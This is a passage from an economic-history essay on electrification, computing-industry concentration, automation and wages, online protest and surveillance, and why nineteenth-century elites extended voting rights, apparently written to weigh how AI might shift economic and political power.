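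Connection raised the number of strikes by about 11% and the number of strikers by 42%. Strikes for higher wages, which Molinder and colleagues call offensive, rose by almost 10%, and defensive strikes against wage cuts or layoffs rose by 3%. These percentages apply to one plus the number of strikes or strikers, so that parishes with none can be included. The average parish had only about 0.3 strikes in a four-year period, so the 11% estimate implies roughly one extra strike per period for every seven connected parishes, a large increase.

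Workers in most of the extra strikes were therefore demanding better pay, but this was already the more common kind of strike. The 2019 working paper by Molinder and colleagues classes 40% of Swedish strikes in 1906–10 as offensive and 15% as defensive, so both kinds may have grown by similar proportions.

The places where strikes increased are better evidence of bargaining power. Strikes rose outside agriculture and in parishes that were already fairly industrial, where employers would have found it harder to hire replacements. Connection did not significantly increase strikes by farm workers, although electric threshing threatened their jobs. The workforce in connected parishes grew by about 11%. Molinder and colleagues could identify only two strikes in their data that aimed to block new technology, in contrast to the machine breaking of early industrial Britain.

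Workers whose jobs are disappearing have good reason to protest but little bargaining power, while those who are hard to replace can ask for more. New machinery also strengthened the position of workers who were hard to replace, as with the warehouse packers, because it made each day of a strike more costly to their employer. Farm workers were also hard to organise and had no lasting national union until 1918, so their lack of protest doesn't show that they were content.

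Incomes suggest that workers gained, although strike counts can't show whether the strikers won. *Power for progress* (Jayes, Molinder and Enflo, 2025) finds that by 1930 people in parishes that had adopted electricity early earned significantly more than people elsewhere. The gains were largest for low earners and people with only primary schooling, so inequality fell. *Like moths to a flame* (Jayes, 2025) estimates an average gain of 30–45% for people born in these parishes.

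The gains were similar whether local unions were strong or weak. This counts against the institutions view, but national laws and voting rights applied in every parish, so comparing parishes can't measure their effect. In the records of 71 Swedish companies, Jayes also finds some evidence that institutions mattered. Before 1945, companies tended to hire more workers after first appointing an engineer with American experience to the board. After 1945, they tended to cut jobs following such an appointment, and labour's share of revenue fell. Jayes attributes the change to a shift towards serving investors, though Swedish business also changed in other ways after the war.

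### Whose skills gained?

Studies of the United States and Norway differ on how electrification affected workers. *Taking technology to task* (Gray 2013) finds that electrification "hollowed out" American manufacturing. Demand rose for clerical, planning and people skills, and fell for mid-skill jobs that depended on dexterity. Workers at the top and bottom of the skill range gained at the expense of those in the middle.

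*Who Benefited from Industrialization?* (Leknes and Modalsli, 2020) studies Norway between 1891 and 1920, when companies and local governments built more than 140 hydroelectric plants, mostly in the countryside. Sending power over long distances was not yet practical, so industry located near the waterfalls. In municipalities with hydropower, low-skilled manual workers were more likely to move into skilled jobs, and the sons of unskilled workers were more likely to rise above their fathers' occupations. Leknes and Modalsli conclude that the technology favoured skilled work but that employers recruited widely for skilled jobs.

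The studies disagree partly because they compare different workers. A craftsman whose dexterity the factory no longer needs appears as a loss in Gray's data, while a farmhand who learns to run a machine appears as a gain in the Norwegian data, even if his new job is no better than the one the craftsman lost. For similar reasons, Katz and Margo warn in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (2014) against using manufacturing to judge the whole economy. The Swedish data cover all occupations and show the share of medium-skilled workers rising by about 1.5 percentage points.

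But the countries may not have differed as much as the main findings suggest. In an earlier discussion paper, Leknes and Modalsli also reported that intermediate-skilled manual jobs in Norway declined relative to jobs requiring more or less skill. Electricity seems to have been good for people leaving farm work but risky for people with an established manual skill.

### Insull and the pyramids

Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's secretary, took over a small Chicago power company in 1892 and turned it into the city's only large supplier. In 1912 he founded Middle West Utilities, a holding company, which exists mainly to own shares in other companies. By 1930 his group supplied power in about 30 states.

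A small-town utility could rarely sell bonds in New York or employ expert engineers, but a large holding company could do both for it. David and Wright count the flow of capital into holding companies among the reasons electricity became cheaper. But these companies also let a few people control a great deal of other people's money.

Suppose an operating company, which runs the power stations and wires, has capital of $256 million, half raised by selling bonds and half by selling voting shares. Controlling the company takes just over half the voting shares, or about $64 million. A holding company can buy those shares and raise the money in the same way, so about $16 million controls both companies. Two more holding companies on top reduce the sum to about $1 million. Each of the four levels divides the sum by four, so control takes only about 1/256 of the operating company's capital.

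| Company | Capital | Cost of control | Return on voting shares if the operating company earns 8% | Return if it earns 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | $256 million | $64 million | 10% | 4% |
| First holding company | $64 million | $16 million | 14% | 2% |
| Second holding company | $16 million | $4 million | 22% | Can't pay its bondholders |
| Third holding company | $4 million | $1 million | 38% | Can't pay its bondholders |

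The same structure magnifies both profits and losses. When the operating company earns 8% on its capital and pays its bondholders 6%, its shareholders earn more than 8%. Each holding company above it does the same, so the return at the top reaches 38%. If the operating company's earnings fall to 5%, it is still profitable, but the top two companies fail.

Insull's real group was more complicated than this, with companies owning shares in one another, but it had the same weakness. When it collapsed in 1932, hundreds of thousands of small investors lost money, although the power stations kept running. Insull fled to Greece, and after he returned, juries acquitted him of fraud and other charges.

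### State commissions and the break-up

States had been regulating electricity for 25 years when Insull's group failed. Insull had proposed state regulation in 1898. He preferred a state commission, which would set rates and keep out competitors, to city councils, which could build a municipal plant or let a rival lay wires. New York and Wisconsin created such commissions in 1907, and most other states soon followed.

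The rates of regulated utilities fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17, but this is weak evidence that the commissions kept rates down. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, so any rate that was slow to change would have fallen in real terms. In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared states with and without commissions and found no clear effect on rates. Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that utilities in the states that regulated early had lower prices and profits than those in other states before regulation, and that their prices and profits rose relative to the other states afterward. This suggests that regulation protected the utilities more than their customers.

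The commissions had particular trouble with holding companies. A parent company could charge its operating companies high fees for engineering and management, and the operating companies could try to recover those fees from customers as a cost of doing business. A commission could question the operating company but had little power over a parent in another state.

Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. The act required holding companies to register with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, limited most groups to a single connected system, and abolished holding companies more than two levels above an operating company. The industry fought the bill hard, and a Senate inquiry found that utilities had paid for thousands of telegrams to Congress opposing it, some in the names of people who had never agreed to send one.

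Unlike the early railroad laws, this act broke up the holding-company groups. The breakup took two decades, partly because companies challenged the act in court until the Supreme Court upheld the break-up rules in 1946. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Most households still had only one possible supplier, so the act did much more to disperse control of the industry than to create competition. Congress repealed the act in 2005, and large utility mergers followed.

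### Power for farms

In 1930 about 10% of American farms had electricity from a power line, compared with about 85% of other homes. Private utilities estimated that a rural line would cost up to $2,000 a mile. With three farms to a mile, 6% interest on a $2,000 line would come to $40 a year for each farm, before it used any power. On a city street with 50 customers to the mile, interest on the same amount would come to $2.40 a year for each customer.

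President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money for rural lines. Most of the borrowers were cooperatives owned by their customers. The agency's engineers simplified the design of the lines and brought the cost below $1,000 a mile. At $900 a mile and 3% interest, the same three farms would each owe $9 a year in interest. When a cooperative planned to build in an area, some private utilities responded by running "spite lines" to the most profitable farms there.

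By 1940 about a third of farms had power, and by 1950 more than three-quarters did. Leknes and Modalsli summarize studies of American rural electrification that found higher farm productivity, rising property values and lower infant mortality. These are good reasons to think the lines were worth building, but they don't show how many farms would have gone without power if the government had done nothing. Farm incomes recovered in the 1940s, which would have made farmers more attractive customers for private companies.

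The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933, went further by building dams and selling power to towns and cooperatives. Leknes and Modalsli cite research finding that the programme increased farm employment in the short run and manufacturing employment in the long run. It is less clear that public electricity caused these increases, because the authority also improved river transport and controlled floods. Carl Kitchens studied the authority's electricity alone in a 2014 article and found little sign that the places it supplied grew faster than similar places.

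Norway used the law to limit who could own the waterfalls that supplied its electricity. In 1909 foreign investors held 47% of the capital in electricity production and 85% in the chemical industry, which depended on cheap power. Laws enacted in 1917 restricted private and foreign ownership of waterfall rights and returned those rights to the state after 60–80 years. Afterwards there were fewer private projects and more public ones.

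### Cheap motors or public action?

The diffusion view explains the electrification of American factories well. Factories electrified mainly because motors and power became cheap, and most of the change was over by 1929, before the federal government broke up the holding companies or began lending for rural lines. State commissions may have helped utilities borrow and expand, but the evidence that they lowered rates is weak.

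It fits American farms less well. The motor was as useful there as in a workshop, but almost half a century after Edison opened his New York station, private companies had still left nine in ten farms without power. Federal loans probably brought electricity to rural areas years sooner, though perhaps not decades sooner. Public action also contributed to the Swedish results, because the state built the Western Line that brought cheap power to those parishes.

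Cheap motors did not spread control of the electricity supply. The more power people used, the more there was to gain from building large stations and owning many utilities. Dispersing that control in the United States required a law, which Congress passed only after a major collapse had discredited the industry.

Catalini's prediction that suppliers will sell ordinary AI by the unit, like electricity, could therefore come true without making the suppliers less powerful. Electricity customers also had protections that AI customers mostly lack. A utility generally had to serve anyone in its territory who would pay the approved rate, and it could not change how a customer's motor worked. When a company rents an AI model, the developer usually controls the price and what the model will do.

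## Computing: cheap machines and dominant firms

In 1964 IBM rented out a basic System/360, the decade's dominant mainframe, for $2,700 a month. In 1981 it sold a personal computer for $1,565, and a cheap phone now does far more than either machine. Computers have spread even more widely than electric motors, yet a few companies have dominated the industry at every stage. New technology displaced some of them. Antitrust law also helped open the industry, though less reliably.

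### From IBM to the cloud

IBM had about 70% of the mainframe market in the 1960s. The rent for a machine covered its software and the engineers who maintained it, so a company that sold only software had to compete with IBM software that seemed free. Most users were governments, universities and large firms, and a central department usually decided who could run a program.

Personal computers weakened both central computing departments and IBM. IBM developed its 1981 model in about a year by buying the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to license the system to other manufacturers. Compaq and others soon sold compatible machines. By the early 1990s IBM was losing billions of dollars a year, while Intel and Microsoft supplied the processors and operating systems for most personal computers. Buyers got cheaper machines, and much of the profit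 went to Intel and Microsoft because they owned these complementary assets.

The internet then threatened Microsoft, because anyone could use the internet's technical standards. CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web, put the web's software in the public domain in 1993. A new company could reach customers through a website without writing a program for Windows. Several search engines, including AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos, competed in the late 1990s. Even Vaheesan (2026), a critic of Google, accepts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google beat them by offering a better product. Newspapers lost advertisers to Google and later to Facebook.

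In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet, a service now known as the cloud. Start-ups no longer had to buy their own servers, but they came to depend on a supplier that could cut them off, which the maker of a personal computer could not do. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying the network had failed to remove violent posts, and Parler was offline for about a month. By 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, according to Synergy Research Group.

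This history partly supports the diffusion view. IBM lost its dominance in computing without a court ordering its breakup, and users benefited at every stage. But control passed from one small group of firms to another, and Microsoft recovered to become a leader in cloud computing.

### Why software favours large firms

Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. Suppose an inventory system costs a retailer $20 million a year to develop and maintain, and saves it 2% of sales. A chain with annual sales of $10 billion saves $200 million, ten times what the system costs. A chain with annual sales of $500 million saves only $10 million, so it would lose money on the same system. The larger chain can then cut its prices and take customers from the smaller one, and the added sales make its next piece of software even more worthwhile. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar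 Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) cites Walmart's supply-chain technology as an investment that smaller competitors arguably could not have afforded.

*Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen 2020) tests how much this mattered across American industry. A correlation between software use and concentration would prove little, because firms that were already large might simply buy more software. Bessen therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much software an industry uses but should not affect its concentration in any other way. By this estimate, software that firms developed for their own use accounts for most of the rise in concentration since 1980, and the top four firms in each industry benefited disproportionately. The estimate depends on the assumption that the instrument affects concentration only through software, which nobody can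 test fully. But it fits the link between concentration and information technology that Kwon and colleagues found in their century of tax records.

Spending on in-house software grew from $19 billion in 1985 to more than $240 billion a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which summarises a later essay by Bessen. EnterpriseAM reports another of his findings, that the chance of a top-four firm losing that rank within four years fell from over 20% to around 10%. This fall is more worrying than a rise in concentration alone, because it suggests that competitors now find it harder to overtake the leaders.

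The other mechanism is the network effect, which makes a product more useful as more people use it. Ten people on a messaging service form 45 possible pairs, while 100 people form 4,950. A new company with a better service still has little to offer people whose friends all use another one. Windows benefited indirectly. Programmers wrote for it because it had the most users, which gave it the most programs and so attracted more users.

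A network effect favours one company only if that company controls the network. Email is a huge network, but a Gmail customer can write to someone who uses Outlook, so a small email provider can offer access to all of it. Most social networks don't let their users write to people on other networks. Whether a network concentrates power therefore depends partly on who sets its technical rules, and a government can change those rules.

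### Dominant firms and the labour share

Between 1982 and 2012, pay in US manufacturing fell by 16 percentage points as a share of value added, which is the value of a firm's output minus the materials and energy it buys. Autor and colleagues asked whether typical firms had cut the share they paid to workers or whether business had moved to firms where that share was already low. Suppose one firm pays 70% of its value added in wages and another pays 50%. If each has half the market, the average is 60%. If the second firm grows to 80% of the market, the average falls to 54%, although neither firm has changed the share it pays.

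Autor and colleagues used the Economic Census, which surveys American businesses every five years. In manufacturing, 13.2 points of the 16-point fall in the labour share came from value added shifting among surviving firms towards those with low labour shares. The average surviving firm's labour share fell by only 2.9 points, and the effects of firms opening and closing cancelled out. In the other five sectors they studied, including retail and finance, the same shift pulled the labour share down, while the average surviving firm's labour share rose.

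Labour's share also fell most in the industries that became more concentrated. In manufacturing, when the four largest firms' share of sales rose by 10 percentage points over five years, labour's share typically fell by about 1.5 points. The relationship was almost twice as strong in high-tech industries as elsewhere.

But the average increase in concentration was small. In manufacturing, the top four firms' share rose by about one point every five years, or six points over the whole period. Taken literally, the estimate implies that this rise accounts for only about one point of the 16-point fall. Much of the shift must have been towards firms with low labour shares that were not taking over their industries. In retail, the top four's share rose more, by about 14 points. ITIF (2021), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, calculates that the average top-four share across US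 industries rose by one point between 2002 and 2017. Though it covers a later period, this figure is a useful check on claims that monopolies have taken over most of the economy.

Autor and colleagues doubt that weak antitrust enforcement was the main cause. Trends were similar in Europe, where regulators were stricter, and the industries that became more concentrated also had faster productivity growth. Many leading firms therefore probably grew because they were better. A firm could still win a market fairly and then use its position to keep competitors out, which is roughly what American courts have concluded about Google.

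Sales became more concentrated than employment did. Unlike the Pennsylvania Railroad, which had a huge workforce, a software company can serve a whole country with relatively few people. Its engineers may have plenty of leverage over it, but most people who depend on its products don't work for it, so they can't put pressure on it by withholding their labor.

### Automation and American wages

Computers also changed how much different kinds of work paid. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022) attributes between 50% and 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to falling relative pay among workers who did routine tasks in industries that automated quickly.

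Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, updated this research. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the US, and estimated what share of each group's tasks machines took over between 1980 and 2016. In a group that lost 10% of its tasks, wages fell by about 12% relative to other groups. They then used a model to estimate the effects on the whole economy, including what happens when displaced workers compete for other people's jobs.

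| Cause | Share of the differences in wage growth between groups that it explains | Effect on the average wage |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 55.3% | +4.4% |
| New tasks | 8.7% | +7.1% |
| Productivity growth in particular industries | 7.5% | +15.4% |
| Higher markups (prices relative to costs) | 0.7% | −3.9% |

Automation thus strongly affected who gained but did little to raise the average wage. New tasks raised it more, but they mostly benefited highly educated workers, so they did not make up for the losses of the workers machines displaced.

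The 55% figure covers only pay gaps between groups, such as young men without a high school diploma and older women with degrees. It excludes pay gaps within each group and the wealth of the richest 1%, which comes largely from shares and businesses.

Acemoglu and colleagues also report results that weaken the claim. The number of Americans with degrees grew rapidly after 1980, which should have lowered graduates' relative pay. It rose instead, so employers' demand must have shifted towards graduates by much more than the rise in their pay alone would imply. Automation explains only about 14.5% of that shift, and close to 82% remains unexplained. The model also predicts that average wages should have risen by about 23%, but they rose by about 5%. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that they assumed a fully competitive labour market.

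In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) blame slow wage growth on policies that weakened workers' bargaining position, and say that technology had little to do with it. Both work at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by unions. The economist Brad Hershbein told Marketplace (2021) that the decline of unions was another reason for low pay at the bottom of the wage scale.

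Another objection is that the gap between middle and low wages was flat or falling in the 30 years after 1987. ITIF (2021) cites this as evidence against the theory that technology raises inequality by rewarding education. It is good evidence against that theory, because middle earners have more schooling than low earners and should have pulled ahead. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that automation raised inequality, since automation replaced many middle-wage jobs in factories and offices and so could have held down middle wages.

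Recent work by Acemoglu and Restrepo suggests that automation and bargaining power are hard to separate. They found that firms often automated the jobs of people who earned more than similar workers elsewhere (Dizikes 2026, *Study*). This targeting accounts for about 10 of the 52 percentage points of inequality growth that they now attribute to automation. It also cancelled out 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation, because firms were seeking lower wages more than better production. Union jobs often paid this kind of premium. A strong union could therefore give an employer a reason to automate, and automation could then shrink the union, so assigning each cause its own percentage is partly artificial.

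### Did antitrust open the industry?

The best evidence that antitrust law can spread a technology comes from the case against AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system and whose research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor. In 1949 the Justice Department accused AT&T of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market. A 1956 settlement let AT&T keep its equipment maker but required it to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of most other businesses.

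*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) examined the 7,820 patents covered by the settlement, many of which had nothing to do with telephones. It compared how often later inventions cited these patents with how often they cited other companies' patents of the same age in the same technology. Citations to the Bell patents rose by about 17% over the first five years, mostly because of young and small companies. Citations did not increase in telecommunications. AT&T still bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so competitors could use the patents for free but had hardly anyone to sell to. Forcing an AI developer to publish its models could have little effect for a similar reason, if its rivals had no way to reach customers.

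The ban on AT&T entering other businesses also helped computing. When Bell Labs created the Unix operating system around 1970, AT&T could not market it as an ordinary product, so it licensed Unix to universities cheaply and let them read the code. Unix became the model for much of the software that now runs the internet.

IBM's case is harder to judge. The Justice Department sued it in January 1969 for monopolising the computer market. A month earlier, IBM had announced that it would begin to price software separately, and it did so in June 1969. The threat of a suit probably influenced the decision, since IBM knew that the department was investigating, but the rising cost of writing software was another good reason to charge for it. Separate pricing gave existing independent software firms a much better chance of competing. The department dropped the case in 1982 without having won anything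 in court.

On the same day, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms in 1984. These firms no longer had a reason to favour AT&T's equipment or its long-distance service. Regulators had already started to open the network. From 1968 the Federal Communications Commission allowed customers to connect other companies' devices, which later included modems, and in 1983 it exempted online services from the fees that long-distance carriers paid. These rules probably did as much as the break-up to make home internet access cheap. In 2005 one of the seven firms bought its former parent and took the AT&T name, which partly reversed the break-up.

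The Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft in 1998, and the courts found that it had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by discouraging computer makers from promoting the Netscape browser. A judge ordered the company to split in two, but an appeals court overturned that order in 2001. Under a settlement that ran until 2011, Microsoft had to share technical information and could not retaliate against computer makers that promoted competing software. Some people credit the case with giving Google room to grow. This is plausible because Microsoft controlled the browser most people used to reach Google, but nobody can know what Microsoft would have done without the case.

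Google now faces two cases of its own. In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it their default search engine. These payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. A year after the ruling, the judge banned exclusive deals and required Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep its Chrome browser and continue to pay for default placement.

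Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states want a ban on paying for defaults, arguing that Google can otherwise buy future defaults "with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the whole ruling, arguing that it competed on merit. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

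The other case concerns the systems that place advertisements on websites. In April 2025, a federal judge in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally tied its advertising exchange to the software that publishers use to sell space. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google sell both products. In September 2026 she ordered changes to Google's conduct but no sale. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that her order will change very little. The Justice Department called the order substantial but left open an appeal. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission, by contrast, thinks only a partial sale would fix the same conduct.

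Institutions therefore made a real difference to who could use computing technology, but they acted slowly. The search case began in 2020, and six years later Google can still pay to be the default search engine. The 1956 settlement took seven years, but it came when the transistor was still new and many of the firms that would use it did not yet exist.

### Protest and surveillance online

Fast mobile internet has made it harder for governments to keep the public's approval. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya combined maps of mobile coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries. Approval of the government fell as coverage spread, but only in countries that did not censor the internet. Among those countries, approval fell more where the government censored newspapers and television.

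Regions that got coverage early might have differed in other ways, so Guriev and his colleagues also used lightning as a source of natural variation in coverage. Frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the spread of mobile networks, regardless of local politics. They also found that news of real corruption affected opinion more in places with coverage, which suggests that people were partly learning the truth about their rulers. In Europe, governing parties lost votes as coverage spread, and populists gained them rather than other opposition parties.

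Russia provides a natural experiment on how social media affects protest. Pavel Durov founded the social network VK while he was at university in St Petersburg, and his fellow students were among its first users. VK therefore spread early in the towns those students came from. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), by Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova, compares these towns with the home towns of people who attended the same university a few years earlier or later. A 10% increase in VK's use raised the chance of a protest during the 2011 demonstrations by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%.

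VK seems to have increased protest by helping people coordinate, since it did not make them more hostile to the government. If anything, support for the government was higher where VK was popular. The protests didn't remove the government. The network effect that made VK useful to protesters also made it worth controlling. Durov left VK in 2014, saying he had refused to give the security services data on Ukrainian protesters, and owners friendly to the Kremlin took full control.

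China's government relies on both censorship and surveillance. In a randomised experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools to reach the uncensored internet. Access alone had almost no effect, because few students used it to read politically sensitive news. Students who also received temporary incentives to read foreign news kept reading it after the incentives ended and became more critical of the government. Censorship can therefore work without blocking everyone, as long as most people don't look for what it hides.

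Even censored networks can help protesters. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu used 13.2 billion posts from the Chinese network Sina Weibo to trace how protests and strikes spread between cities. They found that Weibo helped both to spread, although hardly any posts openly organised them.

Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) looks at what local governments do once they can watch their critics. Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu compared changes in counties that had adopted them with changes in counties that had not yet done so. Surveillance led to more spending on public security and more arrests of political activists, but less provision of public goods. Counties may have adopted the systems when they expected trouble, so this is weaker evidence than the lightning or the VK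 study. The pattern still fits the leverage view. A government that can't tell who might revolt has a reason to keep everyone fairly content. Once it can identify its opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. AI can now do more of the surveillance, but these counties still needed police officers to make the arrests.

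## Why rulers shared political power

The leverage view depends on the historical claim that elites extended political rights because they needed ordinary people or feared them. Most of the evidence comes from Europe between 1830 and 1920, when governments that had answered to a small minority gave the vote to most adults. Need and fear are separate motives, since a government may fear a crowd of unemployed labourers even if no employer wants their work. AI that did most jobs would end the need for most workers, but it would not by itself end the danger of a riot.

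### Why a promise was not enough

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses a model in which a rich minority governs a poor majority to explain why elites offered the vote and not just money. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, but occasionally, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war, a revolt could succeed. The rich can then try to buy off the poor with transfers, but the poor know that the rich will stop paying once the danger passes. If the rich extend the vote instead, the majority sets taxes from then on, so the transfers continue even when revolt is no longer a threat.

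Suppose a poor person earns y a year, could receive a transfer of T, and would earn R a year after a revolution. The chance that any given year brings a threat is q, and β is what a pound next year is worth compared with a pound now. If the rich pay only when threatened, the poor will revolt if

R > y + T × [1 − β(1 − q)]

The right-hand side is the steady yearly income that the poor would value as much as the promise. With the vote, they get y + T every year. If y is £20, T is £10, R is £25 and β is 0.9, the choices compare as follows.

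| What the poor expect | Equivalent steady income |
|---|---|
| Revolution | £25.00 |
| Transfers only when they threaten revolt, with a threat 1 year in 20 | £21.45 |
| Transfers only when they threaten revolt, with a threat 12 years in 20 | £26.40 |
| The vote | £30.00 |

When the poor can rarely threaten a revolution, the rich can prevent one only by giving them the vote. When threats are common, the poor can count on regular payments, so the rich can keep power. A well-organised working class might therefore get benefits instead of the vote.

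Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected their formal result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction. In the example, the prediction is clear only when threats are very rare or fairly common. If they came at a rate in between, such as one year in ten, workers who expected to get the vote at the next threat would accept a transfer this time, so the rich would put off reform. But if the rich always put it off, workers would stop expecting the vote and would revolt.

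The model also makes two unsafe assumptions, that an attempted revolution always succeeds and that the rich can't take the vote back. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848 but took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850.

### Britain from Peterloo to 1884

After soldiers attacked the reform meeting at Peterloo in 1819, Parliament passed laws against large meetings and the radical press. Acemoglu and Robinson count Peterloo among the disturbances that led to the Reform Act of 1832. But the Act came thirteen years later, and Peterloo is better evidence that a government with obedient soldiers can refuse demands for reform.

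The 1832 act gave seats to the big industrial cities and votes to townsmen who occupied property worth at least £10 a year. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, who said he wanted to prevent "the necessity of revolution". But Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, points out that Grey said this in November 1830, months before the bill existed. Osborne thinks that by "revolution" Grey meant a drastic change to the electoral system, such as votes for all men, not an uprising. That seems right in context, so the best quotation for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory doesn't support it.

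The Swing riots provide stronger evidence. In the winter of 1830–31, farm labourers across southern England burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their work. Most of the riots fell between two general elections, and the second, in 1831, was effectively a referendum on parliamentary reform. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. After adjusting for earlier results and local conditions, each additional riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by pro-reform politicians. Riots 50–75 kilometres away had no clear association with the result, and the riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before their peak.

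The reformers' average share rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the two elections. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this increase to the riots, but by their main estimate the riots would have raised the share only to 48.1%, which is closer to two-fifths of the increase. Other methods gave estimates of the effect two to five times as large. One of these methods used travel time from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began, because the riots spread from there along the main roads.

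Saiegh (2024) argues in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* that the larger estimates are misleading because they ignore differences in how constituencies responded. He concludes that the historical evidence doesn't show that the riots got the bill passed or that fear influenced the voters. The smaller estimate doesn't depend on the Sevenoaks method, but it is more likely to be biased by unrecorded differences between places with and without riots.

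Members of Parliament seem to have been less frightened than voters. In March 1831, before the election, the bill passed a crucial vote by 302 to 301. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck) finds that petitions and peaceful agitation influenced this vote more than violence did. Urban unrest had some effect, but rural riots had none. Some members also had a selfish reason to vote for the bill, because their counties stood to gain seats. The bill passed by only one vote, so any of these influences could have been decisive.

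The rioters' violence helped other people get the vote, but the rioters themselves got nothing. The act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and farm labourers were not among the new voters. In November 1831 a writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each, pays the five most influential in full and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. The comparison is fair, because middle-class and working-class reformers had campaigned together and the act gave the middle-class reformers a reason to stop.

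Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867 increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Acemoglu and Robinson stress the role of an economic downturn and the riots in London's Hyde Park the previous summer. Carlisle, in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, thinks it is unclear why the act passed, since a Conservative government carried it a year after the Liberals had failed with their own bill. One explanation is that the Conservative leader, Benjamin Disraeli, hoped the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the Conservatives lost the next election, and that the electorate grew by 145% in the boroughs but only 45% in the counties, where the party was strong. But Disraeli may have misjudged the election, so this doesn't settle his motives. Popular pressure probably made some reform likely, and party rivalry determined how far it went.

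Few British politicians in 1867 thought they were handing over control. According to Reviews in History's *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867*, they did not see reform as a first step towards democracy, and one Liberal MP spoke of admitting "a few of the best of the working men". This fits poorly with the theory that elites deliberately extend the vote to commit themselves to redistribution.

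The evidence that fear drove reform is weakest for 1884, when Parliament roughly doubled the electorate again. Aidt and Franck note that Liberal and Radical leaders organised protests that year to put pressure on their own Whig allies. The protests were therefore partly a tactic in a dispute between politicians.

Studies of many countries give fear a larger role. Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) uses worldwide data going back to the beginning of representative government and finds that extensions of the vote to poorer classes were responses to revolutionary threats. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that a European revolution was associated with a 75% increase in the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. If the chance of reform in a given year was 4%, that would raise it to about 7%. This evidence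 is useful for testing whether fear led to reform, because politicians rarely cause revolutions abroad. But a foreign revolution spreads ideas as well as fear, and the link was stronger between countries with similar languages, as one would expect if ideas mattered.

### Strikes in coal and transport

Strikes show more directly than riots that rulers need people. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that coal gave workers unusual power. By 1900 factories, cities and navies ran on coal, and most of it travelled from a limited number of mines to the ports along a few railway lines. So miners and railwaymen could stop much of an economy, even though they were a small part of its workforce. Miners also worked underground in small groups, away from supervisors, which made it easier for them to organise. Mitchell thinks the later switch to oil weakened labour,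 because oil needed fewer workers and companies could redirect tankers around a strike.

Some strikes did win workers the vote. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and the workers' party called a general strike that many miners joined. Within a week parliament gave every adult man a vote and gave extra votes to men with property or education. A second strike, in 1902, failed to remove the extra votes.

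In October 1905 a strike on Russia's railways grew into a general strike, and Tsar Nicholas II promised an elected parliament with power over legislation. By 1907 his troops had restored order, and he rewrote the electoral law in favour of landowners. Workers had good reason to distrust a concession made under threat, even the right to vote.

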